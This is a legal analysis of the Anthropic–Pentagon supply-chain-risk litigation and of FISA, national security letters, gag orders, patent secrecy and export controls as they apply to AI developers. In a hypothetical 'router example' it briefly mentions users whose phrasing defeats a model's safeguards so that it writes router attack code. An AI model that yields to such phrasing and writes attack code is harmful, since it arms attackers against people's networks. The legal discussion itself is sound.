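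The memo made a serious technical mistake in warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access it. To alter anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it. Michael, who wrote the warning, repeated it in a court declaration on March 17. In his next declaration, a week later, he left out the shut-off warning and described only the risk in new versions.

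A short exchange of letters could have corrected this mistake. Lin held that the Fifth Amendment had entitled Anthropic to hear the accusations and answer them before the bans took effect, and she saw no emergency that justified acting first.

The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity", and did not defend it. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, because it had barely argued the point. It also lost some claims against agencies that had not taken part or had taken only interim steps. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude or to honour the two limits, and she left it free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

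### The ruling in Washington

The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) heard the challenge under section 4713. On April 8 it refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during a war.

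The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile acts, so the government had to show ill intent. Katsas instead gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and read "deny" as declining to grant or allow. On that reading, the statute is about "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The result alarmed CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

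After removing motive from the definition, the majority had little trouble applying it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the facts the court relied on. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary (quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Huamani, 2026).

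This evidence looks weaker when compared with the California record. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Before the bans, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the military operation. But the majority asked whether the Pentagon's prediction was reasonable, which did not require proof that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. It gave the department extra deference because the question concerned national security.

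The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department thought essential, not because the company campaigned for AI regulation. It held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the ban. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

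Henderson had called the ban "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she read the statute, with its legislative history, as aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also objected that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction on its product becomes a certain manipulator, not just a possible one, as soon as the department finds the restriction unreasonable.

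Henderson's reading of the text is stronger, though not by much. Lawyers usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary rather than Congress's own account of the threat. In the majority's favour, Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, and "any person" is plainly wider than the "adversary" of section 3252.

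The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since the definitions differ, but they are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin was judging the posts and the boycott as well as a designation, and she had more evidence of anger. Still, both courts considered the same dispute and the same March 3 determination, and Lin saw punishment for criticism while the other court saw a disagreement over terms.

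### What is in force

The D.C. Circuit's decision leaves the section 4713 ban in place, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Lin's ruling sets aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's boycott, and stops most of the agencies in the case from carrying out Trump's order. Civilian agencies can therefore buy Claude, though none has to. In August, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

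On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, noting that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

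Parts of the government never stopped working with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and briefed senior officials on it. Amodei met White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together. Lin cited news reports from around then that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had banned Anthropic's products the month before.

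### What became of the two limits

Nobody compelled Anthropic to supply Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, so in a narrow sense the negotiated limits held. The government instead punished the refusal and turned to suppliers that would accept its terms. Anthropic's limits covered only Claude, so the Pentagon can try to use another company's model for lawful surveillance that Anthropic would have forbidden.

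Anthropic estimated that the full set of punitive bans would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's first injunction came within four weeks, and the government later cited reports that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing. A smaller developer might not have been able to afford two lawsuits or wait for the result.

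The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also gives developers an incentive not to build technical controls. If a supplier is a risk because it can enforce its restrictions, a developer with working controls is more exposed than one whose limits exist only in writing. If OpenAI and the Pentagon had a dispute over a task that OpenAI's software had blocked, officials could cite the Anthropic decision against the company.

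The developer in the router example would have a stronger legal position if it only withheld the attack steps. A safety report is not a product in the Pentagon's systems, so withholding one does not easily fit either definition of supply chain risk. If the Pentagon already buys a model and the developer trains it to refuse to write router attacks, that fits the majority's definition much better.

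It is also unclear whether the Pentagon respected the two limits while it was still using Claude. The limits stayed in the usage policy during the phase-out, but Anthropic had no way to check.

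## What can foreign intelligence law make an AI developer hand over?

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but that refusal does not exempt its users' conversations from surveillance law. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) can make an AI developer hand over what particular users typed and what the model answered, help agencies collect those users' future conversations, and keep the demand secret. It probably cannot make a developer hand over a safety report or the weights of its main model. Officials would have a weak case for using it to make a developer retrain a model.

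### What the Act is for

Congress passed FISA in 1978, after revelations that agencies had spied on Americans without warrants. The Act regulates how the government collects the communications of foreign intelligence targets, including foreign officials, spies and members of terrorist groups. It involves a company because a target's messages pass through the company's equipment, not because the government wants to know about its products. The Defense Production Act would be more useful to an official who wants to know what a model can do.

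Under Title I of FISA, a judge approves the surveillance of each target separately. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008 as part of Title VII, lets agencies choose foreign targets abroad without asking a judge about each one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates that there were 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Section 702 expired in June 2026, but collection under it can continue until March 2027 because of transition rules Congress wrote in advance.

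### A Section 702 directive, step by step

The process starts when the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification covering up to a year. The U.S. Code section *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States* requires them to attest that obtaining foreign intelligence is "a significant purpose" of the collection. They must also submit rules for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep about Americans, and searching the results. The certification does not have to identify the facilities or premises where the collection will happen.

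The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of federal judges that works mostly in secret, then has 30 days to review the certification and the rules. It checks them against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. In an emergency, the two officials can start collecting first and submit the certification within seven days. Because the court approves the rules rather than individual targets, an agency can target a new chatbot user mid-year without going back to a judge.

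The agencies may not intentionally target anyone in the United States, or an American anywhere. They also may not target a foreigner as a way to target a particular person in the United States. These bans also protect Anthropic and OpenAI, which could receive a directive but could not be its targets.

The directive is a written order from the same two officials to an electronic communication service provider. It can require the company to immediately provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition". The company must protect the secrecy of the collection and disrupt the target's service as little as possible. If it keeps records of its help, it must store them under security procedures that the officials approve. The government pays for the help at the prevailing rate.

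Like the Defense Production Act, Section 702 shields a company from lawsuits over help it gives in accordance with a directive, even if that help breaks its privacy policy. The protection doesn't cover help outside the directive. If a developer received a directive for one user's conversations and voluntarily added a second user's, the second user might still have a claim.

A company can ask the court to modify a directive or set it aside. The presiding judge must assign the case within 24 hours, and the assigned judge has five days to throw out frivolous arguments. If any argument remains, the judge normally has 30 days from the assignment to decide. The judge can rule for the company only if the directive fails to meet the requirements of Section 702 or is otherwise unlawful, so a conflict with a developer's promise to its users is not enough. The company files under seal, and the judge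 can read the government's classified evidence without showing it to the company.

If a company ignores the directive, the attorney general can ask the court to order compliance. Disobeying that order is contempt of court. Either side can appeal to a special Court of Review and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

Congress wrote purpose limits into the statute, but a developer cannot add its own. For example, the FBI may not search the collected messages using an American's details solely to find evidence of a crime, unless it reasonably believes the search could help prevent death or serious injury, or it needs the material for litigation.

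Outsiders cannot tell how often AI developers receive directives. Anthropic reports that it received between 0 and 99 national security demands in 2024. The range covers both FISA demands and national security letters, which the FBI uses to get customer records.

### An order for a single target

A Title I order requires more work from the government, though the judge hears only the government's side. Officials must show the judge probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the facility they want to watch, which could be a chatbot account. They must also describe the information they want and propose how long the surveillance should last.

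The order can then require a company to provide the information, facilities or technical assistance that the surveillance needs, and to keep the surveillance secret. The company is paid at the prevailing rate. These terms are much the same as those of a directive. The U.S. Code includes "a landlord, custodian, or other person" among those who may have to assist under the court's orders, so a developer would gain little by arguing that it is not a communications company.

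Title I also covers people whom officials can't target under Section 702. Officials can use it against an American in Ohio if they have probable cause to believe that he works for a foreign intelligence service. But they have to show probable cause for each person, so the power is poorly suited to monitoring hundreds of thousands of accounts.

Under one exception in Title I, the attorney general can authorise surveillance for up to a year without a judge's approval. The surveillance must be directed only at channels that foreign powers alone use, or at certain signals from property that they alone control, and the attorney general must certify that it is unlikely to pick up Americans' messages. A public chatbot would hardly ever qualify, since any foreign ministry using it would share it with millions of other users.

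### Which AI companies count as providers

The government can send Section 702 directives only to an "electronic communication service provider". Congress widened this category in April 2024, and *Definitions* in the U.S. Code now lists six kinds of recipient.

| Recipient | When Congress included it | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications carriers | Before 2024 | None |
| Electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages | Before 2024 | A chatbot, though a developer could dispute it |
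| Remote computing services, which store or process data for the public | Before 2024 | A chatbot or a model interface |
| Other communication service providers with access to messages | Before 2024 | A chatbot that fits neither of the two rows above |
| Other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, or may do so | 2024 | A data centre |
| Officers, employees and agents of any of these | Before 2024, with "custodian" added that year | A developer's engineer |

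The 2024 addition doesn't cover places that are mainly hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants. Congress presumably listed these exceptions because the new wording would otherwise cover any café with a wifi router.

The definitions in the second and third rows come from the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law. *The Stored Communications Act at 40* (Pervaiz, 2026) examines how these definitions still determine which companies Section 702 covers. A chatbot company seems to fit the remote computing label well, since ChatGPT processes what the public types into it and stores the history.

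Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and answers are also the contents of electronic communications. Courts have long treated exchanges between a browser and a website this way, even though only a machine is at the other end. She also cites a warrant that a Homeland Security agent sought under the 1986 law for an OpenAI user's data. The warrant suggests the government thinks the law covers OpenAI, but she admits that the agent may just have copied his usual template. Lawyers on a panel described by the law firm Perkins Coie agreed that many chatbots probably fit both labels.

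A developer could argue that it is a party to the conversation and does not carry messages between other people. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue did not become an electronic communication service just by letting customers send it messages through its website. A developer whose chatbot lets several users talk in one thread would have trouble making this argument. Developers could also argue that when Congress wrote "processing" into the law in 1986, it had in mind firms that processed other companies' payrolls, not chatbots. But "processing" is a broad word, and I would be surprised if a court accepted that reading.

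Pfefferkorn wants AI companies to fall under the 1986 law because it requires police to get a warrant for the contents of a conversation. But a company that accepts either classification under that law also becomes a provider under Section 702, which lets agencies collect a foreign user's conversations without a warrant.

Many businesses build products on a developer's model and send it their users' prompts through a programming interface. The developer processes those prompts for any business that signs up, which looks like remote computing for the public. It could object that it serves businesses, not the public, and that it often does not know who typed a prompt. The second objection matters more in practice, because an agency that knows only a target's email address would do better to go to the business that runs the app. A developer that publishes its model's weights for download and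 runs no service has a much stronger claim to fall outside the definition.

A **data centre** that rents out floor space, power and cooling may never see a message, so before 2024 it had a good argument that it was not a provider. The surveillance courts accepted a similar argument in 2022 and 2023 from a company whose name they kept secret, and Congress responded with the new clause about equipment. The clause covers equipment that "may be used" to carry or store messages, which describes almost any server, including one that only trains models. The data centre could still argue that it has no "access" to machines its tenants keep in locked cages. If the machines hold none of a target's messages, a directive to the data centre would also produce nothing.

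The 2024 clause also makes much of the argument about chatbots irrelevant. A developer that runs its model on servers it controls is a service provider with access to equipment that stores messages, regardless of how a court applies the 1986 labels.

### Safety reports, weights and changes to a model

The broad phrase "all information, facilities, or assistance" covers only help that is "necessary to accomplish the acquisition", meaning the collection of foreign intelligence by targeting people abroad. To read what a target typed, an agency might need documents explaining how a developer stores and labels conversations, but it does not need a report on a model's dangerous abilities.

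An agency could still obtain a safety report by accident. If a developer emails a report to a foreign official who is a surveillance target, the agency can collect the email from the email provider, and the developer would probably never know. The ban on targeting a foreigner in order to surveil someone in the United States would apply only if the developer was the real target.

Weights are even further from the statute's purpose, because the government can read a target's conversations with Claude without having a copy of the model. The government might have a better argument for obtaining a customised model that a target had trained on his own documents, since it could describe those weights as data he had stored with the developer. That argument would not entitle it to the developer's main model.

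Some technical changes probably count as assistance. A developer might have to copy a target's conversations to an agency as they happen, or stop deleting them on the usual schedule. The U.S. Code's definition of assistance for FISA's separate immunity provisions includes "another form of assistance". A government lawyer could cite that definition to argue for a broad reading, though it does not apply to Section 702 itself.

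Retraining a model to draw secrets out of a target would go much further, because it would change what the target says rather than just collect it. That would be hard to reconcile with the duty to interfere with the target's service as little as possible. An order to remove a model's refusals for the Pentagon would be unrelated to anyone's messages.

In the router example, suppose one of the dozen customers is a foreigner abroad who works for a hacking group. An agency could target him and get his conversations from the developer. Those conversations contain the phrasing that defeats the model's safeguards and the attack code the model wrote, which is most of what an intelligence service would want from the report. The words "for defensive use only" are on the report, which the agency never requested, so they would not limit how it uses the conversations. Section 702 does not require the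 agency to use the code only for defence either.

The agency could not target the American customers among the dozen. It could target the other foreigners only if it expected to get foreign intelligence from them, and sharing a router trick with a hacker would not be enough by itself.

### Yahoo's refusal

Yahoo is the best-documented example of a company that refused this kind of demand. In 2007 it refused to comply with directives issued under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that preceded Section 702. On November 21 the government asked the surveillance court to compel it. Yahoo argued mainly that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights.

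Most of the Protect America Act expired on February 16, 2008, during Yahoo's case. The Act said that existing directives "shall remain in effect until their expiration". Yahoo conceded that the directives were still in effect but argued that the court could no longer enforce them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected this argument in *In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc*, reasoning that Congress was unlikely to have kept the directives in effect while abolishing the means of enforcing them. Yahoo's reading would have let a company escape enforcement if it had always refused to comply, but not if it had obeyed until February.

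The opinion also shows how hard it is to fight such a case. The government "inexplicably," in the court's word, changed the certifications behind the directives during the litigation, which led to another round of briefs. Yahoo asked for a version of the new classified evidence that its security-cleared lawyer could read, but the court did not make the government provide one.

On April 25, 2008, the court ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo's general counsel revealed years later that the government had threatened to fine the company $250,000 a day if it did not, according to WFAE's *U.S. Threatened To Fine Yahoo $250K A Day* (2014). Yahoo complied while it appealed, so it never had to pay.

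On August 22 the Court of Review upheld the order. According to a summary by the U.S. Department of Justice, the judges let Yahoo argue on behalf of its customers, which would help an AI developer in the same position. But they held that foreign intelligence collection did not need a traditional warrant and that the safeguards made the surveillance reasonable. They did not discuss whether the lower court could still enforce directives after the law had expired.

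With the court's permission, the government also showed documents from the Yahoo case to other technology companies to persuade them to cooperate, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. The public could not read most of the documents until 2014.

Because Section 702 sets no maximum fine and a judge can raise a fine until a company obeys, a fine of $250,000 a day is a poor measure of the risk. That amount comes to about $91 million a year, which a large AI developer could afford.

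### Why directives outlived the law

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress extended it by ten days and then, on April 30, by about six more weeks, after the Senate declined to take up a three-year renewal that the House had passed (The Washington Times, 2026). Democratic support then collapsed when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). A last attempt at a short extension failed in the House on June 11 (ABC News, *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA*, 2026). The next day, the sunset clause repealed all of Title VII, including Section 702.

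U.S. Congress' *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2008) had provided for this with transition rules that keep Title VII measures in force "until the date of the expiration" of the particular order, authorisation or directive. The rules also preserve the surveillance court's jurisdiction and the companies' immunity. Yahoo's argument about enforcement would be even weaker today, because Congress has written down what the court had to infer in 2008.

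The surveillance court's latest order is secret, so its expiry date comes from people who have described it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) cites lawmakers and their aides as saying that the court approved a year of surveillance in March 2026. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) dates the approval to March 17. The Brennan Center campaigns for tighter limits on this surveillance, but it agrees with the government that companies must keep complying. Companies face heavy fines if they stop, and they face no lawsuits for complying.

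It is less clear whether a developer that had never received a directive before June 12 could be given one now. The developer could argue that Congress saved existing directives but did not allow new ones. The government would answer that the March authorisation is still in force, that Title VII still applies to it, and that Title VII includes the power to issue directives. The government's reading fits the text better, but the Yahoo case did not test it, because Yahoo received its directives before the lapse.

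The March 2027 date may not be completely firm either. Under Section 702, if officials apply to replace an authorisation, the old one stays in effect until the court rules. Officials might try to use this clause to gain a few more weeks. A company could reply that officials cannot renew an authorisation under a law that Congress has repealed. The Congressional Research Service believes that once the court's authorisation expires, the government will generally have to seek Title I orders for individual targets.

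In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. An executive order could direct the agencies' own collection overseas, but without a supporting statute it would probably not oblige an American developer to help.

### The attempt to restore Section 702

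Supporters of Section 702 want to bring it back before January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Republican Senator Mike Rounds has described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act before the new Congress arrives, and expects a renewal next year to produce "a very different 702".

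Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, opposes renewing Section 702 without major reforms. On November 12 more than 25 civil society groups objected to adding it to the defence bill so late. They want agencies to get a court order before searching the collected messages for Americans' private communications. By November 18 negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the bill, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on December 4, reported no decision.

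H.R. 8035 would extend Section 702 unchanged, including the 2024 clause about equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, S. 3893 would require a warrant for searches about Americans and narrow the definition of a provider. The warrant rule would restrict what agencies do with messages after collecting them, so a developer would still have to hand them over. The narrower definition could release some companies from that duty. If it removed the 2024 clause, data centres would benefit most, while a chatbot company would again have to argue about what Congress meant by "processing" in 1986.

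## What can national security letters obtain, and when can a developer be made to stay silent?

A court has some role in both kinds of surveillance under FISA, but an FBI official can use a national security letter to demand customer records without going to a judge, and can usually forbid the company to reveal the demand. The FBI can use such a letter to identify a chatbot user, but not to obtain the user's conversations or a developer's safety findings. The government has only a few narrow powers to stop a developer from discussing its own research. The government is not known to have used any of them in late 2026, when the NSA asked AI companies to pause research on breaking encryption.

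### What a letter can obtain

The main statute for national security letters is 18 U.S.C. 2709, *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*. The FBI director can sign a letter or delegate this to senior headquarters officials and the heads of field offices. The signer must certify that the records are "relevant to an authorized investigation" to protect against international terrorism or foreign spying, which is a much easier test to meet than probable cause. An investigation of an American may not rest solely on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as attending a protest.

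Each letter must specify a person, entity, telephone number or account. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015 partly to stop officials from using letters for bulk collection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*. The FBI therefore cannot use a letter to ask OpenAI for a list of all ChatGPT users.

The FBI may request a customer's name, address, length of service, and local and long-distance toll billing records, which for a telephone company means a list of calls. Another part of the statute mentions "electronic communication transactional records", and the FBI has used that phrase to ask for far more. In 2004 it asked Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, for records including a customer's web browsing history and online purchases. The public learned this when a court released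 the FBI's full letter in 2015.

Justice Department lawyers advised in 2008 that the FBI could obtain only the listed records, or their close equivalents for electronic messages. The FBI asked Congress to widen the list, and in 2016 the Senate fell two votes short of the 60 needed to advance the change.

For an AI developer, the list would normally cover the name and address on an account and the date the customer opened it. Many developers also charge businesses by how much they use a model, so they keep detailed logs for billing. The FBI could argue that these logs are the modern equivalent of a telephone bill. The argument is reasonable for the time and size of each request, but not for what the user typed, because federal law treats that as the contents of a communication.

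Section 2709 does not cover test results, safety reports or model weights, because they are not customer records. The other letter statutes do not help the FBI much here, since they cover financial records, credit reports and certain records about government employees with access to classified information. A bank might have to reveal who paid for a Claude subscription, but it would have no information about the conversations.

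A developer could also argue that section 2709 does not cover it. The section applies to a "wire or electronic communication service provider", and the equipment clause that Congress added to FISA in 2024 did not change this wording. A chatbot company that only stores and processes data for the public, and does not carry messages between people, may therefore fall outside section 2709 even if it could receive a Section 702 directive. But the developer would gain little from winning this argument, because a prosecutor in a criminal investigation can get basic account details with a grand jury subpoena.

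In the router example, a letter could give the FBI the names and addresses of some of the dozen customers. The FBI would first need something that identified each account, which it might get from the testing body's copy of the report. It would also need a link to terrorism or foreign spying, so an ordinary criminal using the attack code against a hospital for ransom would not be enough.

Section 2709 also limits how the FBI shares the records. The FBI may share them only under the attorney general's guidelines, and may give them to another federal agency only if they are "clearly relevant" to that agency's authorised responsibilities. These limits apply whether or not the company asked for them, although many agencies have responsibilities broad enough to meet the relevance test.

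The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reports the number of national security letters every year, most recently in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), which covers 2025. The FBI issued 12,150 letters in 2016 and 13,850 in 2019. One letter can contain several requests, and the 2019 letters contained more than 63,000.

The FBI has also obtained records without a proper national security letter. For several years after the September 11 attacks, its agents gave telephone companies "exigent letters", which claimed an emergency and often promised a subpoena later. The Justice Department's inspector general found that many of these practices broke FBI guidelines and federal privacy law, according to the privacy group EPIC's page *National Security Letters*. A developer that receives an urgent letter should check which statute it cites before handing anything over.

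### The ban on telling anyone

A letter comes with a nondisclosure order only if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company may then tell only its lawyer, the people whose help it needs to comply, and anyone else the FBI permits. Those people must keep the secret too. The FBI can ask the company to name anyone it tells except its lawyer. Someone who knowingly breaks the ban to obstruct an investigation risks up to five years in prison.

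The company can challenge the letter and the disclosure ban separately under 18 U.S.C. 3511. It can ask a federal district court to modify or cancel the demand for records if complying would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful". If the company ignores the letter, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce it, as with a Section 702 directive.

A company can challenge the ban by filing its own petition or by notifying the government that it wants a judge to review it. The government then has 30 days to ask a court for an order, and must state specific facts that support the need for secrecy. The judge must grant the order if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms, and can read classified evidence that the company never sees. Meanwhile, the company must stay silent. The court must rule "expeditiously", but the law sets no deadline.

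Merrill's lawsuit led to the notice procedure. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York held that the First Amendment does not let the government silence a company and leave the company to start a lawsuit. The court said the ban could survive if the government offered to go to court whenever a recipient objected. It also said that judges could not treat an official's certification as conclusive. Congress wrote the notice procedure into the statute in 2015. The FBI had dropped its demand for Merrill's records years earlier, but he could not publicly identify himself as the recipient until 2010.

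The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the amended law in *In re National Security Letter* (2017), rejecting a challenge by the internet company Cloudflare and the phone company CREDO Mobile. The judges applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a restriction on speech to pass. They found that the law met it because protecting national security is a compelling interest and the law provides for individual review by a judge.

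These bans can keep a company from telling Congress how the letters are used. Cloudflare later said that in 2014 its lawyer Ken Carter told a congressional staff member he was worried about the letters. She replied that the FBI could not legally send one to a company like Cloudflare, and read him the statute to prove it. Cloudflare had already received one, but the ban prevented Carter from saying so. An AI developer lobbying Congress over the definition of a provider could be in the same position.

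Since 2015 the FBI has had to review many of these bans when an investigation closes or reaches its third anniversary. A ban can continue afterward if officials still see a need for it. In ordinary criminal cases, a separate statute lets a judge forbid a company from telling a customer about a subpoena or warrant. The judge must find that telling the customer would endanger someone or seriously harm the investigation, for example by prompting the customer to flee or destroy evidence.

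### What a company may publish

A company that has received secret demands can publish a rough count. The USA FREEDOM Act offers four formats, each using numerical bands.

| How often | What the company counts | Width of each band | Lowest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | Letters and FISA orders separately, in the most detail | 1,000 | 0–999 |
| Twice a year | Letters and FISA orders separately, in less detail | 500 | 0–499 |
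| Twice a year | All national security demands together | 250 | 0–249 |
| Once a year | All national security demands together | 100 | 0–99 |

Anthropic's figure for 2024, between 0 and 99, matches the last format, so the company could have received no demands or as many as 99. The yearly count must also be at least a year old. Under the first two formats, a company must leave the first FISA order it receives for a new product out of its reports for 540 days. AI products change quickly, so the public may learn of an order only after most users have switched to other products.

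Twitter wanted to publish exact numbers for the second half of 2013. The FBI said the numbers were classified, and Twitter sued in 2014. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the appeals court that had ruled against Cloudflare again applied strict scrutiny and ruled for the government. After reading classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see, the court accepted that foreign adversaries could learn from exact figures which services the government was watching and when this changed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

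A company that has received no demands can normally say so, because it is under no disclosure ban. Some companies used to publish such a statement regularly, so that readers would notice if it disappeared. But readers can infer little from a developer's decision to report a range rather than an exact number, since it may do so from the beginning to avoid revealing when the first demand arrives.

### Patent secrecy orders

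All these bans keep the government's own demands secret. It is much harder for the government to stop a developer from disclosing something the developer discovered itself. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying censorship in advance. An official who wants to stop a developer from publishing a safety finding therefore needs a specific legal power and a strong reason.

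The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order a developer to keep an invention secret, but the process starts with a patent application. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency head concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must order the applicant to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it for as long as the agency head wants secrecy. Orders made in wartime or a national emergency can last longer without renewal. Around 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. Someone who wilfully discloses the invention risks two years in prison and can lose the right to a patent.

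The applicant can seek compensation from the agency once the patent office says it would otherwise have granted the patent. If the applicant and the agency cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it thinks fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest. Damage is hard to prove because the applicant has to estimate the sales of a product the government never allowed it to advertise.

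The Act can cover an AI safety finding only if someone has put it in a patent application, and developers rarely have a reason to patent one. A mathematical weakness in encryption is probably too abstract to patent, and few companies would pay for a license to use an attack on routers. A developer might want to patent a defence, though, and would then have to describe the weakness in its application. The Act also requires inventors to get permission before seeking a foreign patent on an invention made in the United States, unless they applied for a US patent at least six months earlier.

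The government has used the Act against civilian cryptographers. In 1978 the patent office issued secrecy orders to George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and to Carl Nicolai, who had helped invent a voice scrambler. Both men went to the press, and the government withdrew the orders within months.

### Classification

Executive Order 13526 of 2009 lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A developer's own finding normally meets none of these conditions. If the developer sends the finding to a government testing body, officials can classify the government's copy and their own analysis, but this gives them no clear authority over the developer's copy.

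The FBI treated Twitter's own tally as classified, but the tally was a count of secret government demands. A router flaw that a developer's model discovers does not come from such demands.

A developer that works with the government can accept, through its contracts and its staff's clearances, a duty of silence that officials would otherwise have struggled to impose. If an agency pays for the research, or its analysts produce some of the results in a joint test, officials can probably classify those results. Employees with security clearances also sign lifelong agreements not to disclose classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the agency's approval, even though the government did not claim that the book contained any secrets.

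Information about nuclear weapon design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it regardless of who produced it. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had researched from public sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. If a developer's safety tests showed that a model could fill in missing steps of a bomb design, the law could restrict the results immediately, without a patent application or contract.

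18 U.S.C. 798 makes it a crime to disclose classified information about the codes or cryptographic systems of the United States or a foreign government. The section defines classified information as anything an agency has designated for restricted distribution for national security reasons. It does not expressly require that the information came from the government, so an official could try to designate a developer's discovery about a cipher that federal agencies use. However, the known prosecutions have involved people who learned secrets through government work, and punishing a company for publishing its own mathematics would raise serious First Amendment problems.

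### Export controls

Export law can apply to a safety finding even if the developer has not filed a patent application or contacted the government, but it restricts private sharing of the finding more than publication. The Commerce Department requires licenses to export listed technology. The list includes technology for products designed to defeat encryption, so a detailed attack on a cipher might be covered. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export. This matters to AI developers because they employ many foreign researchers, although exceptions currently let American companies share much encryption technology with their own staff.

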